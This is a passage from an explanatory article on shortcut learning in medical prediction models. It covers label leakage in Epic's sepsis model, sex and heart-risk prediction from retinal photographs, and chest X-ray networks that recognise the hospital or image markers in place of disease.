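| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as in a random selection of patients. The AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, which may be partly because the researchers represented each stay by its highest score. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within about five hours, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours, which left more time for a high score to occur by chance.

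The Epic model's AUC may have fallen from 0.62 to 0.47 partly because earlier scores are based on less data, so the fall alone does not prove that the model relied on doctors' orders. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of suspicion and 79 on meeting the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15 and the comparison model's by 0.09, so only the difference of 0.06 points to leaked suspicion. This estimate is rough because nursing scores may also contain some suspicion.

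The early scores may have been poor because the orders were missing, because there was too little other data, or both. In any case, doctors could not use them to tell which patients to worry about. Kamran and colleagues call it label leakage when predictions draw on signs that clinicians have already recognised the disease.

### Epic's reply and the MetroHealth trial

Epic told Tech Brew in 2021 that the Michigan test lacked the validation and tuning hospitals need to do before switching the model on. Epic also said in a statement to Healthcare IT News (*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes the model miss more cases and doesn't change the AUC.

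Epic's better argument is that the model should be judged by how patients fare. After the 2024 study, a spokesperson told Becker's (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*) that hospitals with other workflows had published good results with the same model, including 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, had run a randomised trial in its emergency department that compared standard care with sending the alert to both doctors and pharmacists. Flagged patients received antibiotics significantly faster when staff could see the alert, and MetroHealth also reported more days alive and out of hospital.

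A randomised trial is stronger evidence of benefit than any AUC, and this one is compatible with the Michigan findings because an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion could still help if it prompts a pharmacist to prepare the drug at once. But the trial tested the alert together with one team's routine in one emergency department, so the benefit may not extend to a ward where the alert is just another message on the screen. Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation, by Burgin and colleagues, in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

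### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, before the first Michigan paper appeared, and released it in August 2022. The company told Becker's for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that it had replaced its old definition of sepsis with the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, which draws on corporate documents obtained by STAT, reports that the new model relies less on antibiotic orders and that Epic recommends training it on a hospital's own data before use. The new model consists of many decision trees with 66 features, so it is harder to interpret than the regression it replaced.

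In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the model caught, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first order, depending on the site. This is good evidence that the updated model does more than detect those orders. However, a doctor's worry can also show up earlier, for example in more frequent checks of vital signs, and the test does not rule out that the model relies partly on such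 signs.

Most of the alerts are still false. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. The results also leave out patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using scores that early. This excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

Labels based on the revised definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, also depend on doctors' decisions. To apply Sepsis-3 to records, the researchers looked for organ damage along with a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated counts as not having had it. An alert that prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics can also help create the diagnosis it predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for this effect and found no significant change in sepsis rates after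 the new model came into use.

The formal onset can also come too late to be a useful target. In the survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that gives four hours' notice of that onset would have alerted them three hours after that average time.

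In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found another way a high AUC can be misleading. They ran the revised model silently on 31,951 stays in the Tufts hospitals near Boston, so no alert could influence the doctors. They first evaluated it with the common method of using one score per stay. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one.

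This method relies on hindsight, because picking the right eight hours requires knowing when sepsis began. It also ignores earlier false alarms for the same patients. Tuttle and colleagues then went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated the common practice of muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later true ones.

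Tufts used the general version of the model, and local tuning might have improved these figures. At the four health systems in the other 2026 study, individual scores evaluated with a 12-hour horizon had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and that more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Diagnoses that depend on who recorded them

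Delphi-2M, the disease-forecasting model trained on UK Biobank, takes as input a person's diagnoses and their age at each, plus sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. It uses no laboratory tests or drug orders. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* reports that the model also learned from where each diagnosis was recorded, although that is not one of the listed inputs.

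UK Biobank collects diagnoses from participants' own reports, general practitioners, hospitals, and cancer and death registries, but not every source was available for every participant. If a person's hospital records are missing, a whole group of diagnoses usually made in hospitals is missing too. The model never receives the name of a diagnosis's source, but it can infer the source because some diagnoses come almost entirely from hospitals. When one of these is in a person's history, it indicates that their hospital records are included and that other hospital diagnoses can therefore appear.

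Delphi-2M's developers compared its predictions for people with and without hospital records in their history. Predicted rates for diseases that appear only in hospital records were on average ten times higher in people who already had another hospital record. Septicaemia, an infection of the blood, is a hospital diagnosis in 93% of cases, and its predicted rate was eight times higher in the same group.

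Part of this reflects real illness, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker and more prone to serious infection. The developers accept that some of the associations may reflect true disease clusters, but conclude that others appear to be artefacts of how UK Biobank assembled its data. The tenfold figure includes both effects and does not show how much is due to each.

Missing sources should matter much less in Denmark's patient registry, which consists of hospital data. The model's average AUC there was 0.67, compared with 0.69 for later years in UK Biobank, which suggests that most of its ability to rank patients does not come from the British pattern of missing records. The model could still be badly calibrated in Denmark. If it treats any hospital diagnosis as a sign that more will follow, it could overestimate the risks of many Danes.

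UK Biobank enrolled volunteers mostly between the ages of 40 and 70. Because people had to be alive to enrol, the data contain no deaths before enrolment, and recorded mortality jumps from zero at the age when a person joined. The developers warn that a model can wrongly attribute this jump to whatever else UK Biobank recorded that day, such as weight or smoking habits.

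## Retinal photographs that reveal sex and heart risk

A doctor can recognise features such as antibiotic orders and hospital diagnoses once someone points them out. The features that reveal sex in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, have been harder to identify. Eye doctors have examined retinas since the mid-1800s without learning to tell a man's from a woman's. A neural network trained on retinal photographs could do so in most cases, and its makers could not say how. Several groups have since looked for the features behind this ability and found differences between male and female retinas, but these explain only part of it.

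### What one network could predict from a photograph

Poplin and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained their model on 1.78 million photographs from 284,335 patients. About 48,000 of these patients came from UK Biobank, and the rest from EyePACS, a US service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. The model averaged the outputs of ten networks, each with 22 million weights. The researchers tested it on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS.

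The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both groups. Estimates of age in UK Biobank were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 for guessing the average age for everyone. The other predictions were weaker. The AUC for smoking was 0.71, and the average error for systolic blood pressure was about 11 mmHg, compared with 15 for guessing the average. For body mass index, the network barely improved on guessing the average, with an error of 3.29 units compared with 3.62.

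Later papers often report the AUC of 0.97 as "97% accuracy", a different measure. If the scores of men and women follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to about 91% accuracy. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% for a separate network. That accuracy is close to the 85% that the same conversion gives.

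Poplin and colleagues tested their model on two groups, both from sources that had also supplied training data, so the test was not an external validation. Korot and colleagues tested their network externally, on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where many patients have diseased eyes, and its accuracy fell to 78.6%.

### Heart risk, age and blood pressure

Because the photographs contained traces of several risk factors, Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict major cardiac events within five years. Only UK Biobank had data on these events, and its volunteers were fairly healthy. About 11,800 people in the test group had no earlier event, and 105 of them had one within five years.

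| Information used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Photograph | 0.70 | 0.65–0.74 |
| Age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index, smoking | 0.72 | 0.68–0.76 |
| The same five and the photograph | 0.73 | 0.69–0.77 |
| SCORE, a European risk calculator | 0.72 | 0.67–0.76 |
| SCORE and the photograph | 0.72 | 0.67–0.76 |

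People usually quote the photograph's AUC of 0.70 next to SCORE's 0.72. But with so few events, the confidence intervals are wide, and the photograph's interval runs from just below the estimate for age alone to just above the estimate for SCORE. The photograph might predict risk about as well as a full risk assessment, or no better than age alone. Adding it to SCORE did not improve the AUC.

A network that can estimate age to within about three years, and sex almost perfectly, can predict heart attacks without detecting anything wrong with the blood vessels. Sex alone can also predict smoking well in places where far more men than women smoke. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) report that 582 of the 838 men they studied on the Japanese island of Kumejima smoked, but only 123 of the 815 women.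 A model that identified sex perfectly and used nothing else would predict smoking in this group with an AUC of 0.78. That is higher than Poplin and colleagues' British figure of 0.71, though sex probably contributed much less to their result, because smoking rates differ far less between British men and women.

### Heat maps from other, smaller networks

To find out where in the photographs the information was, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps with their smaller networks, each of which made one kind of prediction. Three ophthalmologists who didn't know what the networks were predicting then looked at 100 maps for each prediction and ticked the structures that each map highlighted.

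The maps for sex highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps for systolic blood pressure highlighted the vessels in 98% of cases. For body mass index, 99% of the maps showed only a diffuse pattern or highlighted the edge of the picture.

These maps are weak evidence about the network with the AUC of 0.97, because they came from smaller networks that may have learned other features. Even if the features were the same, a highlighted optic disc doesn't show whether a network used the disc's size, shape, colour, sharpness of edge or the angle at which vessels leave it. The maps also highlighted vessels in at least 71% of cases for five of the seven predictions, so they explain little about how the features used to predict smoking differ from those used to predict sex.

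### Measuring what a person can see

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, list some of the guesses eye doctors were making at the time, from the distance between the optic disc and the fovea (the centre of sharp vision) to traces of mascara.

Takehiro Yamashita's group at Kagoshima University started from properties that ophthalmologists already knew how to measure. In photographs of young adults they measured how oval the disc was, the angles of the main vessels and the colour of the retina around the disc. They described the colour partly by a simple ratio:

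redness = red / (red + green + blue)

A regression then combined the measurements into a probability that the eye belonged to a woman. Its AUC was 0.78, the source of the often-quoted 77.9%. Women tended to have optic discs that were more oval, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener colour around the disc. Every input was a named measurement, but the study covered only about 110 eyes.

Dieck and colleagues replied with their own network, trained on UK Biobank photographs, which identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time. They used it to test ideas about the hidden feature. One idea was that women's retinas have a patchy pattern because each cell switches off one of a woman's two X chromosomes. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome, so they should lack the pattern. The network classified 33 of 36 of their photographs as female, so the researchers dropped the idea.

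The researchers also slid a grey square across 120 photographs and recorded how each position changed the output. This tests directly what the network relies on, unlike a heat map from another network. Covering the area around the disc strongly affected the output in 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula, around the fovea, did so in about half. The researchers then examined hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, and noticed that the angle between the main vessels differed between men and women. Yamashita's group had identified the same feature from anatomy.

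The feature was hard for people to use. Dieck and colleagues put a tutorial on the angle and a quiz with 50 test photographs online. The 210 people who completed the quiz got 54% right on average, and the best got around 70%. Ophthalmologists did no better than the other participants.

Dieck and colleagues evened out the colours of their photographs before training, so their network reached 82.9% largely without the colour difference that Yamashita's group had found. Yet its predictions for untreated and treated photographs overlapped little, which suggests that colour does carry information about sex. Networks can apparently reach similar accuracy using different features, as with the border and the pen mark in the skin-cancer example, so there may be no single set of features to find.

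Korot and colleagues also tested their network on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected because the disc, vessels or macula were not clear enough, and it still got 77.0% right. The features it used must remain detectable despite considerable blur or bad lighting, so they are more likely to be overall colour or the broad layout of the vessels than fine detail. Korot and colleagues suspect subtle variations in brightness. At Moorfields, the network did worse on eyes with disease at the fovea (69.4%) than on eyes without it (85.4%), so the fovea probably matters too, although diseased eyes can differ in other ways.

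### From fourteen hypotheses to five

In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues objected in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* that Yamashita's group had tested about 40 properties on the same few eyes, so some of the differences it found could have arisen by chance. They added that the properties ophthalmologists choose may not be the ones a network uses. They began their own search with a network's behaviour and kept separate photographs for each later step.

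The researchers first trained a network on about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC for sex was 0.66 on new photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from another, Vancouver General Hospital. They then made heat maps and had a program alter retinal photographs until the network's output for "male" or "female" was as high as possible. The "male" versions acquired thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. The researchers used these pictures to form 14 hypotheses that anyone could check with measurements, such as that men's vessels have more branches, rather than treating the pictures as explanations.

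Nine of the 14 differences were significant in 100 new photographs. The researchers retested those nine in 400 others, correcting for the number of tests, and five were still significant. In men's eyes, the vessels had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, and they covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. Men's eyes also had a darker ring around the optic disc.

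The differences shrank enough in the second round to suggest that it was necessary. Researchers often express a difference as an effect size, the gap between two averages divided by the spread within each group. The effect size for the number of branches fell from 1.07 in the first round to 0.27 in the second. For the area of the optic disc, it fell from 0.71 to 0.12, and the difference was no longer significant. Two of the five features that were still significant only just passed, with corrected p-values of 0.045 and 0.048. The 500 photographs came from 367 patients, so some people contributed both eyes. Treating two eyes of one person as independent makes p-values somewhat too low.

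The five features are properties of retinas, and Delavari and colleagues did not show that the network relies on them. To test this, someone would have to thin out the vessels in a man's photograph, or lighten the ring around the disc, and check whether the network's prediction moved towards "female".

### What 26 ophthalmologists learned in 15 minutes

Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach the features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each question showed a man's retina and a woman's side by side, and the participant had to pick the man's. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short presentation on the features and 50 practice pairs with the right answer shown after each, they were right 65.9% of the time. The beginners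 improved from 52.0% to 66.2%, so the ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage.

The doctors' share of correct picks in a test like this can be compared directly with the networks' AUCs, because both are the chance of ranking a random pair correctly.

| Who or what judged the sex | Training photographs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network of Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Network of Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
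| 42 measurements, Kumejima | 1,653 | 0.80 |
| Network of Delavari and colleagues, Vancouver photographs | about 3,300 | 0.73 |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 50 practice pairs | 0.66 |

On the Vancouver photographs, training closed about two thirds of the gap between the ophthalmologists and Delavari and colleagues' network. On the other source, where the network also scored 0.66, it closed the whole gap. It closed a little under a third of the gap to the best network's 0.97, so most of what that network can do remains unexplained. Ipek Oruç, who led the research, told the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute that more differences have yet to be discovered.

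The five features may not fully explain the participants' success, either. In the second round, the largest effect size among them was 0.30, for branching points. Someone who always picked the retina with more branching points would be right about 58% of the time, if the counts follow bell curves. Using all five features would give about 65% if they were independent, but four of them measure the same tree of vessels, so the real figure is probably lower. The participants did slightly better than 65%. They may have learned something else from the practice pairs, or judged the vessels better than the measuring software did. A group that practised without hearing about the features would have helped to show how much the features contributed.

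A search like this is also limited by the network it starts from. Delavari and colleagues trained their network on about one five-hundredth as many photographs as Poplin and colleagues did, so it may never have learned the features that raise a network's score from 0.73 to 0.97.

### Kumejima and the diabetic eye

Yamashita and colleagues extended the measuring approach to 1,653 healthy eyes of people aged 40 or over on the island of Kumejima. Of their 42 measurements, 36 describe colour at nine places on the retina. The regression combines the measurements into a "fundus sex index" from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), which averaged 0.35 in men and 0.64 in women. Its AUC of 0.80 is the best result so far for named features, though a doctor can hardly judge an average colour value by eye.

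The index might help reveal what causes the differences between male and female retinas. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023), in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, followed 109 schoolchildren and found that the measurements distinguished boys from girls much better at age 11.5 than at 8.5 (73.1% against 56.3%). That would fit an effect of sex hormones. Eye size may also play a part, since *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* found that more masculine retinas went with longer eyes in both sexes. But eye size can't explain every difference, because the main vessels lie closer to the fovea in longer eyes and also in women.

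In the 2026 study, women with high blood pressure or diabetes had a slightly more feminine index than other women (0.68 versus 0.63 for high blood pressure), but men showed no such difference. This result is fragile because only 27 women had diabetes, the researchers ran many comparisons, and only sex was still linked to the index when they put all the factors into one regression.

In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) looked for sex differences that might matter to patients with diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's small vessels. Doctors treat the disease the same way in men and women, except during pregnancy. The researchers selected 2,967 photographs of affected eyes so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease.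 Two networks trained on these photographs distinguished the sexes with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Heat maps of the networks' predictions highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women may therefore be more prone to swelling of the macula, and men to the growth of abnormal new vessels.

They present this only as a hypothesis, and it is a weak one because it has not been tested with the measurements and new photographs that cut the 2023 list from 14 to five. A simpler explanation is that the pattern may have little to do with the disease. The group's 2023 paper cites an earlier network, designed to show where its evidence lies, in which most of the evidence came from the disc for men and from the macula for women. That work was about sex in general, not diabetic eyes.

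### RETFound and the edge of the picture

Researchers increasingly start from RETFound, a foundation model for the retina. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, not for a specific diagnosis, which others then adapt to many tasks. RETFound was trained on about 1.6 million retinal images. In *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what RETFound responds to when it sorts photographs into healthy eyes, glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy. They used 381 photographs from the public FIVES collection, and RETFound classified 92.7% of them correctly.

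A retinal photograph is a bright circle on a black background. In FIVES, the circle has a radius of 990 to 996 pixels in most photographs of healthy eyes and about 975 to 985 in the others, probably because the photographs were taken or processed differently. RETFound works on a much smaller version of the picture, where the difference is between one and two pixels. When Li and colleagues cropped all the photographs to the area they had in common, which left most of the retina intact, RETFound's accuracy fell to 80.6%. Three networks pretrained on everyday photographs also lost six to seven percentage points. Any model trained on FIVES could thus use the circle's size and position as a shortcut, but RETFound lost the most accuracy without it.

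The researchers next altered the background, meaning everything except the vessels, their immediate surroundings and the disc. When they evened out its colour, contrast and brightness, accuracy fell further, to 68.2%. Accuracy barely changed (80.3%) when they instead painted over background lesions that another program had found. Such lesions are among the signs doctors look for in diabetic retinopathy.

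The test shows that general background appearance mattered far more to RETFound's predictions than the lesions the program found. It does not show that RETFound ignores disease and relies on lighting, because the background contains real signs of illness as well as traces of the camera, and the program may have missed some lesions. Heavily altered photographs also look unlike anything in RETFound's training, and that alone could lower its accuracy.

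Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on RETFound's internal values for FIVES and tested it on 45 photographs from another collection, 15 from each group. It got a third of them right, no better than guessing. A readable model built from measurements of the vessels got 73% to 78%, using vessel outlines drawn by experts. These percentages are rough because the collection is small. When Li and colleagues trained and tested RETFound within the 45 photographs, it got 41 right, but *Evidence-Guided Selection of Retinal Vessel Segmentation Pipelines* (2026) reports 38 for the same photographs.

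### Retinal heart-risk tools in clinics

Doctors can already order a heart-risk estimate from a retinal photograph. On November 27, 2026, the South Korean company Mediwhale (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its software, Dr Noon CVD. *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease* (Yesil, 2026) describes it as the first retinal AI tool with US clearance for predicting the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease caused by narrowed arteries. The software received 510(k) clearance, which the FDA gives when a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

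The software, also called Reti-CVD, had been in use elsewhere for years. By August 2024 the company counted more than 7,500 patient cases at 57 institutions, according to Eyes On Eyecare (2024). Trend Hunter's *Mediwhale Introduced the Dr Noon CVD Software for Retina Analysis* gives a later figure of more than 170 hospitals. South Korean authorities have let doctors prescribe it for about three years, at the patient's expense, while the company collects clinical data. Asia Business Daily's *Mediwhale 'Doctor Noon'... Selected as a New Medical Technology with Evaluation Postponed* reports that a final evaluation will then determine whether health insurance pays for it.

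Mediwhale's technology uses a retinal photograph to estimate how much calcium has built up in the heart's arteries, which doctors otherwise measure with a CT scan. The company says its accuracy is comparable to the scan's, but according to Trend Hunter, this comparison comes from the company's internal data. Even if the comparison is correct, it does not show that people who take the test later have fewer heart attacks.

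The practical case for such a tool is that it needs no blood sample. Poplin and colleagues cite a US heart registry in which fewer than 30% of patients had all the data for a ten-year risk score, mostly because cholesterol measurements were missing. But age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking need no blood sample either. In their study, these five factors together had an AUC of 0.72, and adding the photograph raised it by only 0.01. Dr Noon is a different model with a different training target, and it may add more. Medical Device Network's *Mediwhale secures $12m for AI-powered retina scan* describes it as an adjunct to formal risk assessment, so doctors need to know how much it improves on those five factors in patients and with cameras not used in its training.

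## X-ray models that recognise the hospital instead of the disease

In the FIVES photographs, the size of the bright circle on the black background helped RETFound tell healthy eyes from diseased ones. X-rays contain similar traces of the machine, the clinic and the technician. These traces do harm mainly because the share of sick patients differs widely between hospital wards and outpatient clinics. A network that recognises where an X-ray comes from can therefore predict disease fairly well without finding any sign of it in the lungs or bones.

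### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models to find pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them at hospitals that had supplied no training data. They knew of no earlier radiology study that had done this. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the NIH's own hospital, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH patients, one on Mount Sinai patients and one on both. The table gives the models' AUCs on new X-rays.

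| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each of the two networks trained on data from a single hospital did significantly worse at the other large hospital than at its own. Their results in Indiana did not differ significantly from those at their own hospitals, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the test could have missed a sizeable drop.

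The odd figure is 0.931. The third network ranked patients much better in a mixture of two hospitals than in either hospital alone. The reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Going by those rates, about 92% of the pneumonia X-rays in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the others did. Take a score that depends on nothing but the hospital. It ranks a random pair correctly if the pneumonia X-ray is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, and it ties if both are from the same place:

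AUC = 0.92 × 0.80 + (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) / 2 = 0.86

Zech and colleagues ranked chest X-rays using only the pneumonia rate at the hospital system each one came from, and got an AUC of 0.861. Their image model scored 0.931 on the same data, so knowing the hospital system was enough to get most of the way to that score without using the images.

The networks could have used the hospital, because it is very easy to recognise. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but other parts of the image also contained cues. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suspect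 that this is due to subtle differences in how each hospital takes, processes or compresses its images.

### What happened when the disease rates changed

A network trained to identify hospitals shows only that an X-ray contains information about where it was taken. To test whether pneumonia networks rely on that information, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

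| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, both hospitals combined | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. As the rates became more unequal, it scored higher at the training hospitals and lower in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise, again because of the 39 cases, but the scores from the training hospitals are not, and only the network's reliance on recognising the hospital explains why those rose.

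The network was no worse at finding pneumonia in Indiana than anywhere else. Its 0.815 was the best of the three results in Indiana, and slightly better than the same network's results within Mount Sinai or within the NIH. People often cite the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in the first table as proof that the network failed at a new hospital, but the 0.931 was the misleading number. A hospital that bought the network because of that figure would have expected far too much.

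Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2% partly reflects how the hospital works. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The researchers' program for reading its reports also counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The predictions of a network that recognises Mount Sinai therefore reflect both illness and reporting habits.

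Training and using a network at one hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used machines from different makers, and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

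Some shortcuts would even pass external validation. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. The tube would work as a cue at any hospital, but the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis don't have one. A model that relies on the antibiotic orders in the sepsis records likewise detects what doctors have already done.

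### Covid-19 detectors built from separate archives

In the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, the hospital strongly predicted the disease. In many covid-19 training sets, the source of an X-ray predicted the disease perfectly, because all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt an X-ray detector for covid-19 using two datasets. The first resembled those used for several published models. Its negatives were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH, taken from 1992 to 2015, before covid-19. Its positives were 408 X-rays volunteers had collected online, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. The second dataset was meant to be cleaner. Its 96,270 negatives and 1,596 positives came from the same region of Spain, but the negatives came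 from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups were taken in different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. For networks trained on one dataset, the AUC fell from 0.992 on new X-rays from the same sources to 0.76 on the other dataset. For networks trained on the other, it fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing, even when trained on the supposedly cleaner data.

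The researchers tested two less worrying explanations for the drop. One was that a very flexible network might be unusually prone to shortcuts, but simpler models had the same drop. The other was that the X-rays from scientific papers might show unusually obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included patients with clear lungs. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid-19 in it.

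They then used three methods to find out what the networks were using. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on published figures, and the edges of the picture.

For the second method, which produced counterfactual images, the researchers trained a pair of networks to make negative X-rays look as if they came from the positive set, and vice versa. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The covid-19 detectors usually classified an altered image as its new class. This shows that the alterations together affected the classification, but it doesn't show which ones were responsible.

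To test which features affected a covid-19 detector, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. In one pair, they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image. The detector's estimated probability of covid-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50% (from −13.86 to −0.01 in log-odds). For the positive image, the log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images, also raised the estimate, but only to about 1%. These changes were much larger than those from moving random patches of the same size. The markers therefore strongly influenced the output for these images, but the detector also used other features.

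Some of that evidence was probably also a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, in both the original dataset and the outside one. The difference in shoulder position also existed in both. If such cues correlate with covid-19 in both datasets, they raise the AUC in both. The researchers reasonably conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease, though they did not measure the share directly.

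The faults were mainly in the data. Janizek told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that a network's design had a limited impact, whereas better data made a large difference. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* partly supports this. It describes networks that each test a dataset for one kind of shortcut. In these tests, sharpness and contrast gave away the label in COVIDx, a popular dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A dataset can pass those two tests and still contain another kind of shortcut.

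### Labels printed on X-rays of the arm

Paul Yi, a radiologist at the University of Maryland, and colleagues examined the labels printed on 40,561 X-rays of wrists and other parts of the upper limb. These labels show which side of the body was X-rayed or who took the X-ray. The researchers trained three networks to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, according to Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*.

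| What the network received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 0.844 |
| The image with the label covered | 0.857 |
| The label alone | 0.638 |

A radiologist looked at 500 heat maps from the first network and found that 89% emphasised the label. For the second network, 91% emphasised bones or other anatomy.

The heat maps make the label look more important than the AUCs do. The label alone was a weak predictor, and a network trained without it did slightly better than one trained with it. However, these were separate networks, so the result shows that the bones contain enough information for the prediction, but not that the network trained with labels used that information. Covering the labels only in that network's test images would have shown how much it relied on the labels.

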